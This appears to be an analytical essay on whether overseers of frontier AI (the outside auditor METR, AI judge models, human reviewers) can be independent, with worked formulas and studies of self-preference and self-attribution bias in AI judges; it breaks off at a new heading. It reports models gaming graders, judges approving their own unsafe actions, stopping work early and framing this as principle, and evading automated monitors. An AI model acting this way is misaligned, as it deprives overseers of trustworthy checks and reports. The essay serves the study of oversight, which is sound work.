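# Can any overseer of advanced AI be outside the system it oversees?

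## What would it mean for an overseer to be outside?

An overseer of an AI system is a person, an institution or another AI that checks what the system does and can report on its behaviour, correct it or stop it. People tend to trust overseers because they are independent of what they oversee. A referee, for example, plays for neither team, and a bank examiner should not owe the bank money. That independence is hard to keep with the most capable AI systems, because the companies that build them also hold most of the knowledge about them and decide who gets to look inside.

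Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that the AI company Anthropic launched in November 2026, has several kinds of overseer, one of which is an AI system. Anthropic puts its models through an automated audit. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on the method, an investigator model takes the tested model through about 2,300 simulated sessions, and a separate judge model scores the tested model's behaviour on about 30 dimensions, including honesty. Anthropic runs the whole procedure, so it controls both the judge and the model being tested.

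The company's own safety staff contribute to the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks at release. Their employer sells the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one.

The outside auditor is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. METR (2026) examined Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement. It queried the model through an API, the connection outside software uses, and used information Anthropic supplied. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

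The White House is the nearest thing to a regulator here. In December 2026 it announced that Anthropic and five other companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the government also uses the technology. The US military had already used Anthropic's model in operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, an essay by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board.

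So every one of these overseers has some link to the model or to the company behind it. The Roman poet Juvenal (or a later writer, as modern editors think) raised an old form of the question in a passage about husbands who lock up their wives. He asked who will guard the guards themselves, when a clever wife begins with them. If a second guard watches the first, someone still has to guard the second.

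### Five ties

A tie is any link through which the overseen system, or whoever profits from it, can affect the overseer's judgment. A link counts as a tie even if no one uses it for years.

*Shared origin* ties an overseer to a system produced by the same process. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's own assessment of the dangers of its models, has a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment", in which a Claude model comments on the case for the safety of Claude models. A gap in the training that both models went through would be enough to make the reviewer's verdict wrong, even if nobody put pressure on it.

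*Money* is more familiar. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, and Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds it. The founding member who wrote the Just Security essay says this has not compromised the Board, but still calls it a vulnerability. Financial support can also be in kind. METR took no payment for a long assessment inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

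*Access* is the developer's power to let an overseer in or keep it out. For Mythos 5.1, the version before 5.2, METR (2026) had API access for ten business days. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that by October six METR employees had company equipment and workspace at Anthropic. METR therefore had much more access, and much more to lose if Anthropic withdrew it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually grant such access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

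*Information* ties an overseer to the other side when the overseer must judge from evidence that side produced. METR based its view of Mythos 5.1 primarily on material from Anthropic (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee) and on background knowledge of earlier models. The overseen system can also shape the evidence by behaving differently when tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the Mythos 5.2 system card, which reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, an AI judge found internal signs that the model took the situation for a test and that this affected a substantive choice. By cheema's reading, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

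*Appointment* is the power to pick the overseer. Meta chose many of the Oversight Board's initial members, though the Board now recruits new members itself. Each company in the White House agreement will hire its own auditor.

### Three meanings of "outside"

Calling an overseer "outside" may mean that no causal link runs from the overseen system to the overseer. Hardly anything meets this standard, and it is doubtful that anything useful could, because checking a system requires evidence about it, and evidence is a causal link. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a research organisation, is about as distant a reviewer as one can find. It compared Anthropic's system card for two earlier models with four older Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes the aim as judging the documentation,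 and the centre did not set out to test the models. But the cards all came from developers, so even this review depended on a causal link to the systems.

A more usable meaning is that the overseer has links to what it oversees, but they do not bias its verdict. There is some mildly encouraging evidence on this, because METR depends on Anthropic for access but has twice published criticism of its risk reporting. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other faults, it found that a staff survey in the report was weak evidence because of its sample size and framing. Later that year, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but called it plausible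 that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

That counts against the crude view that an overseer with ties to a company will say whatever the company wants to hear. It is much weaker evidence that the ties had no effect, since METR might have written a harsher review without them. A finding that would block a release would be a harder test of the overseer's independence.

Financial auditing has terms for this difficulty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, which took effect in 2001, treats independence as a state of mind, marked by objectivity and lack of bias. An auditor with this state of mind is independent *in fact*. Because outsiders can seldom observe a state of mind, the SEC added a second test, independence *in appearance*. An auditor fails this test if a reasonable investor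 who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor is not capable of impartial judgment, so suspicion alone is not enough. The SEC wanted both tests because it wanted audits to be sound and investors to believe them, since an audit that nobody believes is of little use to the market. The SEC also lists forbidden relationships, but SEC (2022) guidance describes compliance with the list as "necessary but not sufficient".

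Much of the dispute over METR is about whether it appears independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers no, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant in METR's position would probably have to step aside, given these ties, the free tokens and Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement at any time. The essay does not identify any finding that METR distorted, and it praises METR's candour. A test of appearance does not require evidence of distortion, though a reasonable observer who knew all the facts would also know about the two critical reviews.

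AI judges fit these terms badly. A judge model owns no shares and has no friends at the company, so it would pass a checklist written for accountants. But its training may still bias it towards the model it scores, so it can be less independent in fact than in appearance.

An unbiased overseer can still miss the same problems as the system it oversees. Two scrupulous doctors who learned from the same faulty textbook will overlook the same disease, so a second opinion from one on the other's patient is worth little. An overseer is therefore outside in a third sense if its failures do not share a cause with those of the system it oversees. If a model writes insecure code because its training data were full of the same mistake, a judge trained on those data is likely to pass the code, however fair its instructions. This kind of independence also comes in degrees, and it can be measured.

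### When two checks miss the same fault

Suppose that two checks examine the same set of faults. The first misses a share p1 of them and the second a share p2. The chance P that a fault gets past both is

P = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between the two checks' misses. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Give each check a variable that equals 1 when it misses a fault and 0 when it catches it. The average of the product of the two variables is P, so their covariance is P − p1·p2. Each variable has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), with its own p. Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and solving for P gives the line above.

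If two checks each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, ρ is 0 and P is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If ρ is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.09, and P rises to 5.5%. Out of a thousand faults, 55 get through instead of 10, although neither check has become worse on its own. If ρ is 1, P is 10% and the second check adds nothing. With ρ still at 0.5, each check would have to cut its miss rate from 10% to about 2% to bring P back down to 1%.

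The first "check" can be the overseen system itself, as when a model reviews its own work before submitting it. The question is then how often the overseer misses the errors that the model missed. Researchers can measure how similar the errors of different AI models are.

Even an overseer with no link to the system would share some of its failures, and ρ would not fall to zero, because some faults are hard for everyone to catch. If half of all faults are easy, for example, two checks might both catch all of those but each miss 20% of the other half, independently of the other. Each check would then miss 10% of all faults, and 2% would get past both, twice the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all faults.

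### Distance and knowledge

An overseer with no access has few ties to the company it oversees, but it sees little. METR's work at Anthropic shows that an overseer sees more with closer access. METR's summary on Mythos 5.2 relied on API access and what Anthropic had told it. For a broader understanding, METR referred readers to a later assessment based on "much more internal information". METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent over eleven weeks at the company for that assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, they interviewed about fifteen employees and went through internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use.

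METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could speed up other developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Access to the non-public evidence made METR's verdict better informed, but the redactions left readers less able to check it.

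Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep access as a way to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own, and adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. Holding no equity would remove one financial tie. Deeper access makes evaluators more dependent on the company for that access, but it can also reduce their need to take the company's word, because they can check for themselves. Brundage and colleagues use this difference to rank audits on a proposed four-level scale. Auditors rely on what the company tells them at the lower levels and could rule out significant deception at the highest. Brundage and colleagues do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.

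The joint-miss formula gives a rough idea of how much an auditor's distance helps. Suppose a company's internal check and an embedded auditor each miss 10% of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Then 5.5% of faults get past both. A distant auditor whose misses were uncorrelated with the company's could miss 55% of faults, and still only 5.5% would get past both. The numbers are only illustrative, but they are a fairly strong argument for a distant auditor, even a poorly informed one.

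An overseer can be a stranger to the company and still make errors that are highly correlated with the company's. If it works only from a system card, it learns about the faults that the company found and chose to report. When the internal tests miss something, the card will not mention it, and the overseer will almost certainly miss it too. Lowering the correlation takes evidence that the company did not produce, and getting such evidence usually requires access. METR ran only a small number of its own tests on Mythos 5.1, but those tests had a chance of catching something that all 212 of Anthropic's benchmark scores had not revealed.

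## Can an AI judge be independent of the model it judges?

An AI judge is a language model that scores, reviews or monitors a model's output. Developers rely on such judges because models produce far more text than people can read. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated audit of about 4,100 investigations, most of which contained many separate conversations.

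An AI judge's most important ties are to the model it judges. Both may have learned from the same text, or one may have learned from the other. The judge may also score the same work differently when the conversation presents it as the judge's own. These problems have different remedies, and a judge can avoid one and still be badly affected by another.

### How judge and judged come to resemble each other

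Language models first learn to predict text, much of it from the same public internet, so even models from rival companies can pick up the same mistakes.

Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote. According to Anthropic, the training data of Mythos 5.1 included "synthetic data generated by other models". Errors in the older models' text can pass into the new model.

An AI judge is less independent of a model trained on its feedback. After learning to predict text, a model usually goes through a stage of training that makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers a rater would prefer. When the rater is a language model, its mistakes affect the scores, and the new model learns to give answers that the rater wrongly prefers. If the developer later uses the same rater as a judge, the new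 model will do well partly because it was trained to give answers that rater prefers.

To assess Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, Anthropic had a variant of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, score about 1,000 transcripts on 15 dimensions of Claude's "constitution", the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. In the system card, Anthropic warns that a model that reasons like its grader may score well for reasons unrelated to the constitution. It did not think this had much effect on the results, but it cited as evidence a test for self-preference, which is a different problem.

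Traits can even pass between models through data that seem unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the numbers and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Numbers from a model with harmful tendencies also passed on some of those tendencies. The effect largely vanished when the two models were made from different base models, the starting versions from which developers make finished models.

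A short calculation shows why a common base matters. Let t be the small change in parameters that turned the base model into the "teacher", the model that writes the numbers. Let the matrix J describe how the base model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about J·t. Suppose a "student" starts from the same base and takes one small training step to reduce the squared error between its output and the teacher's. Its parameters move in the direction Jᵀ·J·t. The inner product of that direction with t is |J·t|², which is never negative. To a first approximation, then, imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, cannot move the student's parameters away from the teacher's and will usually move them closer. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. The argument fails for a student with a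 different base because its J is different.

A developer cannot make a judge independent of a model built on the same base model just by reading the training data and deleting suspicious passages. A judge with a different base model mostly avoids this problem, but it may still have learned from the same internet text.

### Counting shared mistakes

Two models that are usually right will agree most of the time, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike they are. If two models each have 90% accuracy and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%. Their results therefore match on 82% by chance. An older measure called error consistency corrects for this by taking the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

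k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When the two models are equally accurate, k is the same number as the correlation ρ in the joint-miss formula.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure. Error consistency treats two wrong answers as a match even if they differ. It also ignores how confident the models are, so a model that gives two options 49% and 51% looks completely different from one that gives them 51% and 49%. Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), the new measure, fixes both problems. For multiple-choice questions, CAPA works as follows.

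The first quantity is observed agreement. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add up the products, and average over all questions:

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p1(option) · p2(option)

This is how often the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities.

Chance agreement comes next. Let a1 and a2 be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and let n be the number of options. Two independent models would agree on the correct option with probability a1·a2. They would both be wrong with probability (1−a1)(1−a2), and if wrong answers fall evenly on the n−1 wrong options, they would then coincide once in n−1 times:

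c_exp = a1·a2 + (1−a1)(1−a2) / (n−1)

If the number of options varies, 1/(n−1) is averaged over the questions. CAPA is then the same ratio as before:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A value of 0 means the models agree as much as independent models with the same accuracy would. Positive values mean they agree more, and negative values mean they agree less.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, always putting all their probability on one option, and each gets 80 right. They are both wrong on 12 questions and pick the same wrong option on 9 of them. Both are right on 72, so they give the same answer on 81, and c_obs is 0.81. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.653, so CAPA is about 0.45.

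If one of these models judges the other without an answer key, passing every answer that matches its own, it passes 9 of the other model's 20 wrong answers. It would pass only one or two if their errors were independent. The overall score it gives is 81%, which equals the observed agreement between the two models.

### Similar models get higher scores

Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on answers from 39 models. They asked every model 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard questions in 14 fields, each in a multiple-choice and an open form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its CAPA similarity to each judge. In the open form, the models answered in their own words, and the judges marked the answers right or wrong without an answer key. A judge's score for a model was the share of the model's answers it marked right.

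All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to be more like a capable judge. With the judged model's accuracy held fixed, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, but all remained statistically significant. They were generally weaker for the larger judges.

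In one case, the judge was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. It marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice form, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge ranked the weaker model higher.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human recruiters to prefer candidates like themselves. The judge in the 100-question example passed the answers that matched its own and had no preference for any model, so the name may suggest more partiality than there is. Between two equally accurate models, such a judge gives the higher score to the one that shares more of its mistakes, even if the answers are anonymous.

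The evidence is correlational. To show that similarity itself raises scores, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and Goel and colleagues describe that as an open problem. The arithmetic above still makes a causal link plausible, at least for judges that have no answer key.

Differences in models' weaknesses also seem to help when one model trains another, even a larger one. Goel and colleagues used small models already trained on a task to label examples for training larger ones. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the large models started at 75.1% accuracy on average and gained 7.4 points, which took them past their supervisors. They tended to gain more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 with the accuracy gap between the two models held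 fixed.

### Are models' mistakes growing more alike?

Goel and colleagues also used results from a public leaderboard to sort 130 models into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group, so that closely related models would not distort the result. On both benchmarks they used, the more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. The trend also held within individual subjects and was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

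Similarity rose only slightly with the difficulty of the questions, so strong models' shared failures on a few very hard questions do not seem to explain much of the trend. A preliminary look at models with an alternative design called Mamba suggests that changing a model's internal design may not be enough to reverse the trend.

Fewer mistakes can get through even when a model and its judge make more similar mistakes. Suppose that a model and its judge each err on 20% of cases, with a correlation of 0.5. By the joint-miss formula, they err together on 12% of cases. If their successors each err on 5% with a correlation of 0.8, they err together on only about 4%. But the new judge misses 81% of the new model's errors, whereas the old judge missed 60%. A developer's systems could therefore improve while its judge became less useful as a check on them.

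The sample ends in early 2025, and models have changed a lot since then. Indirect evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) think that most models are probably related to some degree, either because they were trained on similar data or because one was trained on another's outputs. They add that how to measure this relatedness is still an open question.

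*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), however, found that ten recent models still differ clearly in which story ingredients they choose. Each model was given a list of 200 one-sentence ingredients (events, characters, settings and styles) and picked the 20 most useful for a single story, repeating the task 30 times. From the picks alone, a simple classifier identified the right model 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. This is mildly reassuring, though models can pick different stories and still make the same mistakes in code.

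### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to score its own outputs above equally good outputs by others. A strong model may score its own answers highly because they are better, so showing self-preference requires establishing that the outputs are equally good, which is hard.

Pombal and colleagues avoided this problem by using criteria that a computer can check. In one experiment, the judge had to decide whether a program would pass particular tests, and running the program showed whether it did. They measured how often the judge marked failed tests as passed, then divided the rate for its own programs by the average rate for programs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

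Across 5,685 tests, most of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. The ratio was about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. Despite its high ratio, GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Because no rate can exceed 100%, a ratio of 20 means that GPT-5 wrongly passed at most 5% of the tests that unrelated models' programs failed. On a second benchmark, with simple instructions such as a ban on commas, most ratios were a little above 1, and just two were statistically significant.

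Shared error could explain much of this. If GPT-5 writes a program that fails a test, it has probably mishandled the case the test covers, and it is likely to mishandle that case again when it judges the program. It is more likely to catch a mistake it would not have made itself. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty and for the quality of the judge, but these controls may not rule out shared error, because a case can be easy for most models and hard for the one that got it wrong. Recognition may also play a part, since they found that self-preference is related to a judge's ability to identify its own outputs.

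Subjective criteria leave more room for bias. Self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by people. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were more susceptible than criteria about accuracy. With no answer key available, the study used a majority vote of five models instead. Pombal and colleagues point out that this understates the bias, because every model family in the study had a vote.

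Chae and colleagues reached a different conclusion with their story selections. The same ten models scored all 300 selections three times each on a seven-point scale, without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the largest gap, at 1.09 points. But nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections highly, so the gap probably reflects good selections more than bias.

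Once the researchers accounted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, 0.18 points of self-preference remained. Two of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, barely distinguished between selections, placing at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. Without those two judges, self-preference dropped to 0.003 points.

The self-preference effect disappeared only when Chae and colleagues dropped two judges, which is reason for some suspicion. They therefore ran another analysis with all ten judges, which let the bias differ from judge to judge, and again found no significant self-preference on average. The bias varied a lot between judges, however, so individual judges may still be biased even though the average is near zero. They also cite Roytburg and colleagues (2026), who attributed almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges'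 difficulty in assessing the quality of responses.

The program and story results are compatible if much of what looks like self-preference is shared error. A model judging its own faulty program can repeat the mistake it made when writing it, whereas a choice of story ingredients has no right answer to be mistaken about.

### The same action in a different place

Self-attribution bias is an AI judge's tendency to rate the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the judge's own. Researchers measure it by keeping the output the same and changing how they present it. It differs from self-preference, which concerns which of several outputs a judge favours.

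Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, did this with 10 models. In the baseline, the judge saw an action in the user's message at the start of a new conversation. In a second setup, the action appeared in one of the model's own earlier messages, and the user then asked the model to rate it. In a third, the model produced the action and rated it in the same response.

Khullar and colleagues had GPT-5 write patches for real software bugs and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting half. AUROC was 0.99 when GPT-5 rated the patch in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch appeared in an earlier turn, and 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the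 patch in one response. Failing patches accounted for most of the drop, because their ratings rose the most.

The effect on safety decisions could be larger. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in code telling the model to write something unsafe. They kept only the cases where the model complied, then asked it whether to approve the resulting patch. In one setting, the model was five times more likely to approve the patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

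Simply naming the author had little effect. When the prompt said that insecure code had been written by another model rather than by the model rating it, the average rating typically changed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale.

The bias was strongest when the judge had actually produced the action. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same two positions, AUROC stayed at 0.99. Developers often test monitors on stored examples written by other models or people, so they can easily miss the bias. But actual authorship cannot be the whole cause, because ratings also shifted in 200 computer-use scenarios that none of the judges had produced. Giving the judges more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

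Some safety researchers worry that a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own goals, might cover for copies of itself when it serves as a monitor. The models Khullar and colleagues tested were very unlikely to be scheming, but their lenient ratings could have much the same result. A monitor's leniency is therefore weak evidence that it is scheming. The tasks were short and simple, however, and the researchers did not test how large the effect is when a model works independently for a long time.

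### What a name on the work does

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges who had made each selection, though not always truthfully. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally without knowing who had made them. They then showed the judge each selection both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model".

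The label "your own" raised scores by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, compared with the other label. The actual source of the selection had no significant effect. All ten judges shifted in the same direction, but Claude Opus 4.7 did so by raising its scores for work labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 by lowering its scores for work labelled as another model's. When the experiment was repeated with 90 research proposals, the label "your own" raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility.

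This effect is close in size to the one in the coding study by Khullar and colleagues, even though they found that naming the author mattered little. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. Naming the author looks unimportant in the coding study mainly because the position of the code mattered so much more. A label may also influence judgments of originality more than judgments of security.

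Anthropic tests its models for this bias because Claude models judge other Claude models in its audits. In the version of the test described in the Mythos Preview card, the tested model grades transcripts of an AI agent at work, some of which show unacceptable behaviour, such as the agent giving itself extra permissions. A small Claude model that is not among those tested wrote all the transcripts, but the prompt attributes each one either to Claude or to another leading model. Anthropic then compares the scores.

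Claude Haiku 4.5 measurably favoured transcripts with the Claude label, especially when the prompt reminded it that it was Claude. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Anthropic's result for Mythos Preview, measured on "a previous version of the model", was below 0.1 points and not significantly different from zero. In September 2026, however, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, of 0.1 points.

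These small figures are good evidence that a label alone does not sway Claude models much on this task, but much weaker evidence that a Claude model is a good judge of another Claude model. Anthropic used transcripts from a separate model to keep the judge's ability to recognise its own work from affecting the result. The test therefore cannot detect a bias that depends on such recognition. It also cannot detect shared blind spots, because a judge that overlooks a fault will overlook it under both labels, and its two scores will be the same.

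### What blinding and a change of judge can remove

Developers can remove the effect of labels by leaving them out. Moving the action into a fresh conversation avoids the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues found, and they call this fix relatively easy. It takes more computation, because a follow-up question in the same conversation lets the system reuse computation it has already done. The extra computation seems worthwhile when the monitor decides whether a risky action goes ahead.

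Blinding is harder when the work reveals its author. The story selections contained no text by the models, yet a classifier could still often tell them apart. Ordinary prose contains many more clues. Chae and colleagues had a model that was not one of the judges rewrite all the research proposals in a uniform style. That might work for an essay, but rewriting a log of an agent's actions could remove details that the judge needs to see.

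Using a different model as the judge prevents it from favouring its own answers. It can still favour answers from models in its own family, as Pombal and colleagues found. Choosing a judge from another company should reduce this bias. A panel of judges from several families also reduced it in their experiments, but did not eliminate it.

Blind spots that two models share are the hardest to deal with. Removing names and starting a fresh conversation do nothing about them, and a new judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Developers can use CAPA to look for such a judge by comparing candidates on questions with known answers. A somewhat less accurate judge may be the better choice if its errors overlap less with the model's. But similarity on exam questions may be a poor guide to whether two models would overlook the same deception in a long transcript, and developers often have no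 answer key for checking this.

This problem arises in the audits that AI companies run on their own models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the model's evaluators came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The post concludes that some verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Another judge from the same family would do little to answer that objection, even if the judge were perfectly impartial. In the coding experiments, researchers could find the judges' mistakes by running the programs. Many of the things an audit tries to measure, such as whether a model is honest, have no equivalent test.

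## Are human reviewers still outside when AI does the testing?

Employees at AI companies read some of the transcripts, interpret the scores and decide whether to release the model. If they could check the AI judges' work against the raw evidence, the blind spots that models share would matter less. But the evidence for a single release now includes hundreds of thousands of transcripts, and other models largely determine which ones a person reads.

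### How Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic itself ran most of the tests reported in its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. The alignment assessment, which looks for deception, hidden goals and other unwanted behaviour, began while the model was still in training.

The first large body of evidence came from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts of these attempts. Its previous model, Opus 4.7, summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

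Anthropic's most worrying finding about the training was that Opus 4.8 increasingly speculated about graders. In about 0.1% of the attempts, it considered how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Anthropic found no sign that this led to worse outward behaviour.

The automated audit drew on a largely handwritten list of about 1,300 scenarios. Two investigator models each worked through the list, for a total of 2,600 investigations. One was Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, and the other was a variant of Opus 4.7 without safeguards. Each investigator played the user, made up the results of the tested model's actions, and could rewind a conversation to try another approach. A separate judge model then scored the transcripts.

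Anthropic's experts inspected "hundreds or thousands of transcripts" by hand and spent over a hundred hours on the whole assessment. Mythos Preview carried out some of the investigations behind the assessment and then reviewed a near-final draft of it. Opus 4.7 summarised the training transcripts, and a variant of it conducted half of the audit.

### What the AI reviewer criticised

For the review, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to many of its internal Slack channels, which held most of the staff's discussion of the assessment, and asked the model whether the draft misrepresented the internal findings or left out important concerns. The review could therefore reveal that Anthropic had published something its staff did not believe, but it was much less likely to reveal that the staff were wrong.

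Anthropic also told the model to avoid discussions of earlier reviews. Without that instruction, it had found information about its review of the Opus 4.7 assessment and written a very similar review.

Mythos Preview called the draft "broadly accurate and candid" and reported no false statements, but it had three criticisms. First, the draft said that speculation about graders had not affected outward behaviour, but no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, which roughly means doing whatever the training process seems to reward, regardless of what the task is for. Second, the draft could have more clearly connected its separate pieces of evidence that Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle. Third, the authors should confirm that one claim about late training held for the version they were releasing.

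The first criticism is serious because it means the reassuring conclusion lacked a test designed to challenge it. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of training-gaming, but it did not include them in the card. The printed reply does not address the other two points, though Anthropic may have addressed them in the final text.

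So an AI reviewer can find a real weakness, and readers learned about this one because Anthropic published the review. But Mythos Preview had no power to delay the release until someone built the missing test.

### A model that repaired its own tests

Three months earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had disclosed a more direct tie between a model and its tests. Staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the system designed to measure it, and warned that teams may come to accept code changes they don't fully understand.

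Anthropic thought the risk was small in this case because it believed that models trained under its standard practices were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

The second reason is partly circular, because some of the tests that found no evidence ran on infrastructure that the model had helped to repair. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability, before testing, that the model is dangerous. Let m be the chance that the tests miss the danger if it exists, and assume that a harmless model always passes. After a clean result, the probability that the model is dangerous is

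p·m / (p·m + 1 − p)

If a model has a 1% probability of being dangerous before testing, and the tests miss 20% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers that probability to about 0.2%. But if a dangerous model could tamper with the tests, the miss rate might rise to 90%, and a clean result would lower the probability only to 0.9%. If tampering always worked, a clean result would leave the probability at 1%.

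The case therefore depends mostly on the first reason, which is not circular in the same way. It is based largely on experience with earlier models, and Anthropic presumably tested the earliest of them with much less help from AI. But Anthropic wrote that "the evaluation process itself increasingly relies on our models", so each new generation's record is a little harder to trust. In the same card, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting the attention of automated monitors.

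Outside testing is one way to avoid this circularity. The UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, both examined Opus 4.6. If they used their own tools, their results did not depend on any code the model had repaired.

Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but it covered only deliberate sabotage, and honest mistakes seem more likely. A model asked to fix a failing test in a hurry might make it pass for the wrong reason, and neither of Anthropic's two reasons applies to that. An engineer who understands the change could catch the mistake, so the warning about poorly understood code matters as much as the discussion of hidden goals.

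### One model in three roles

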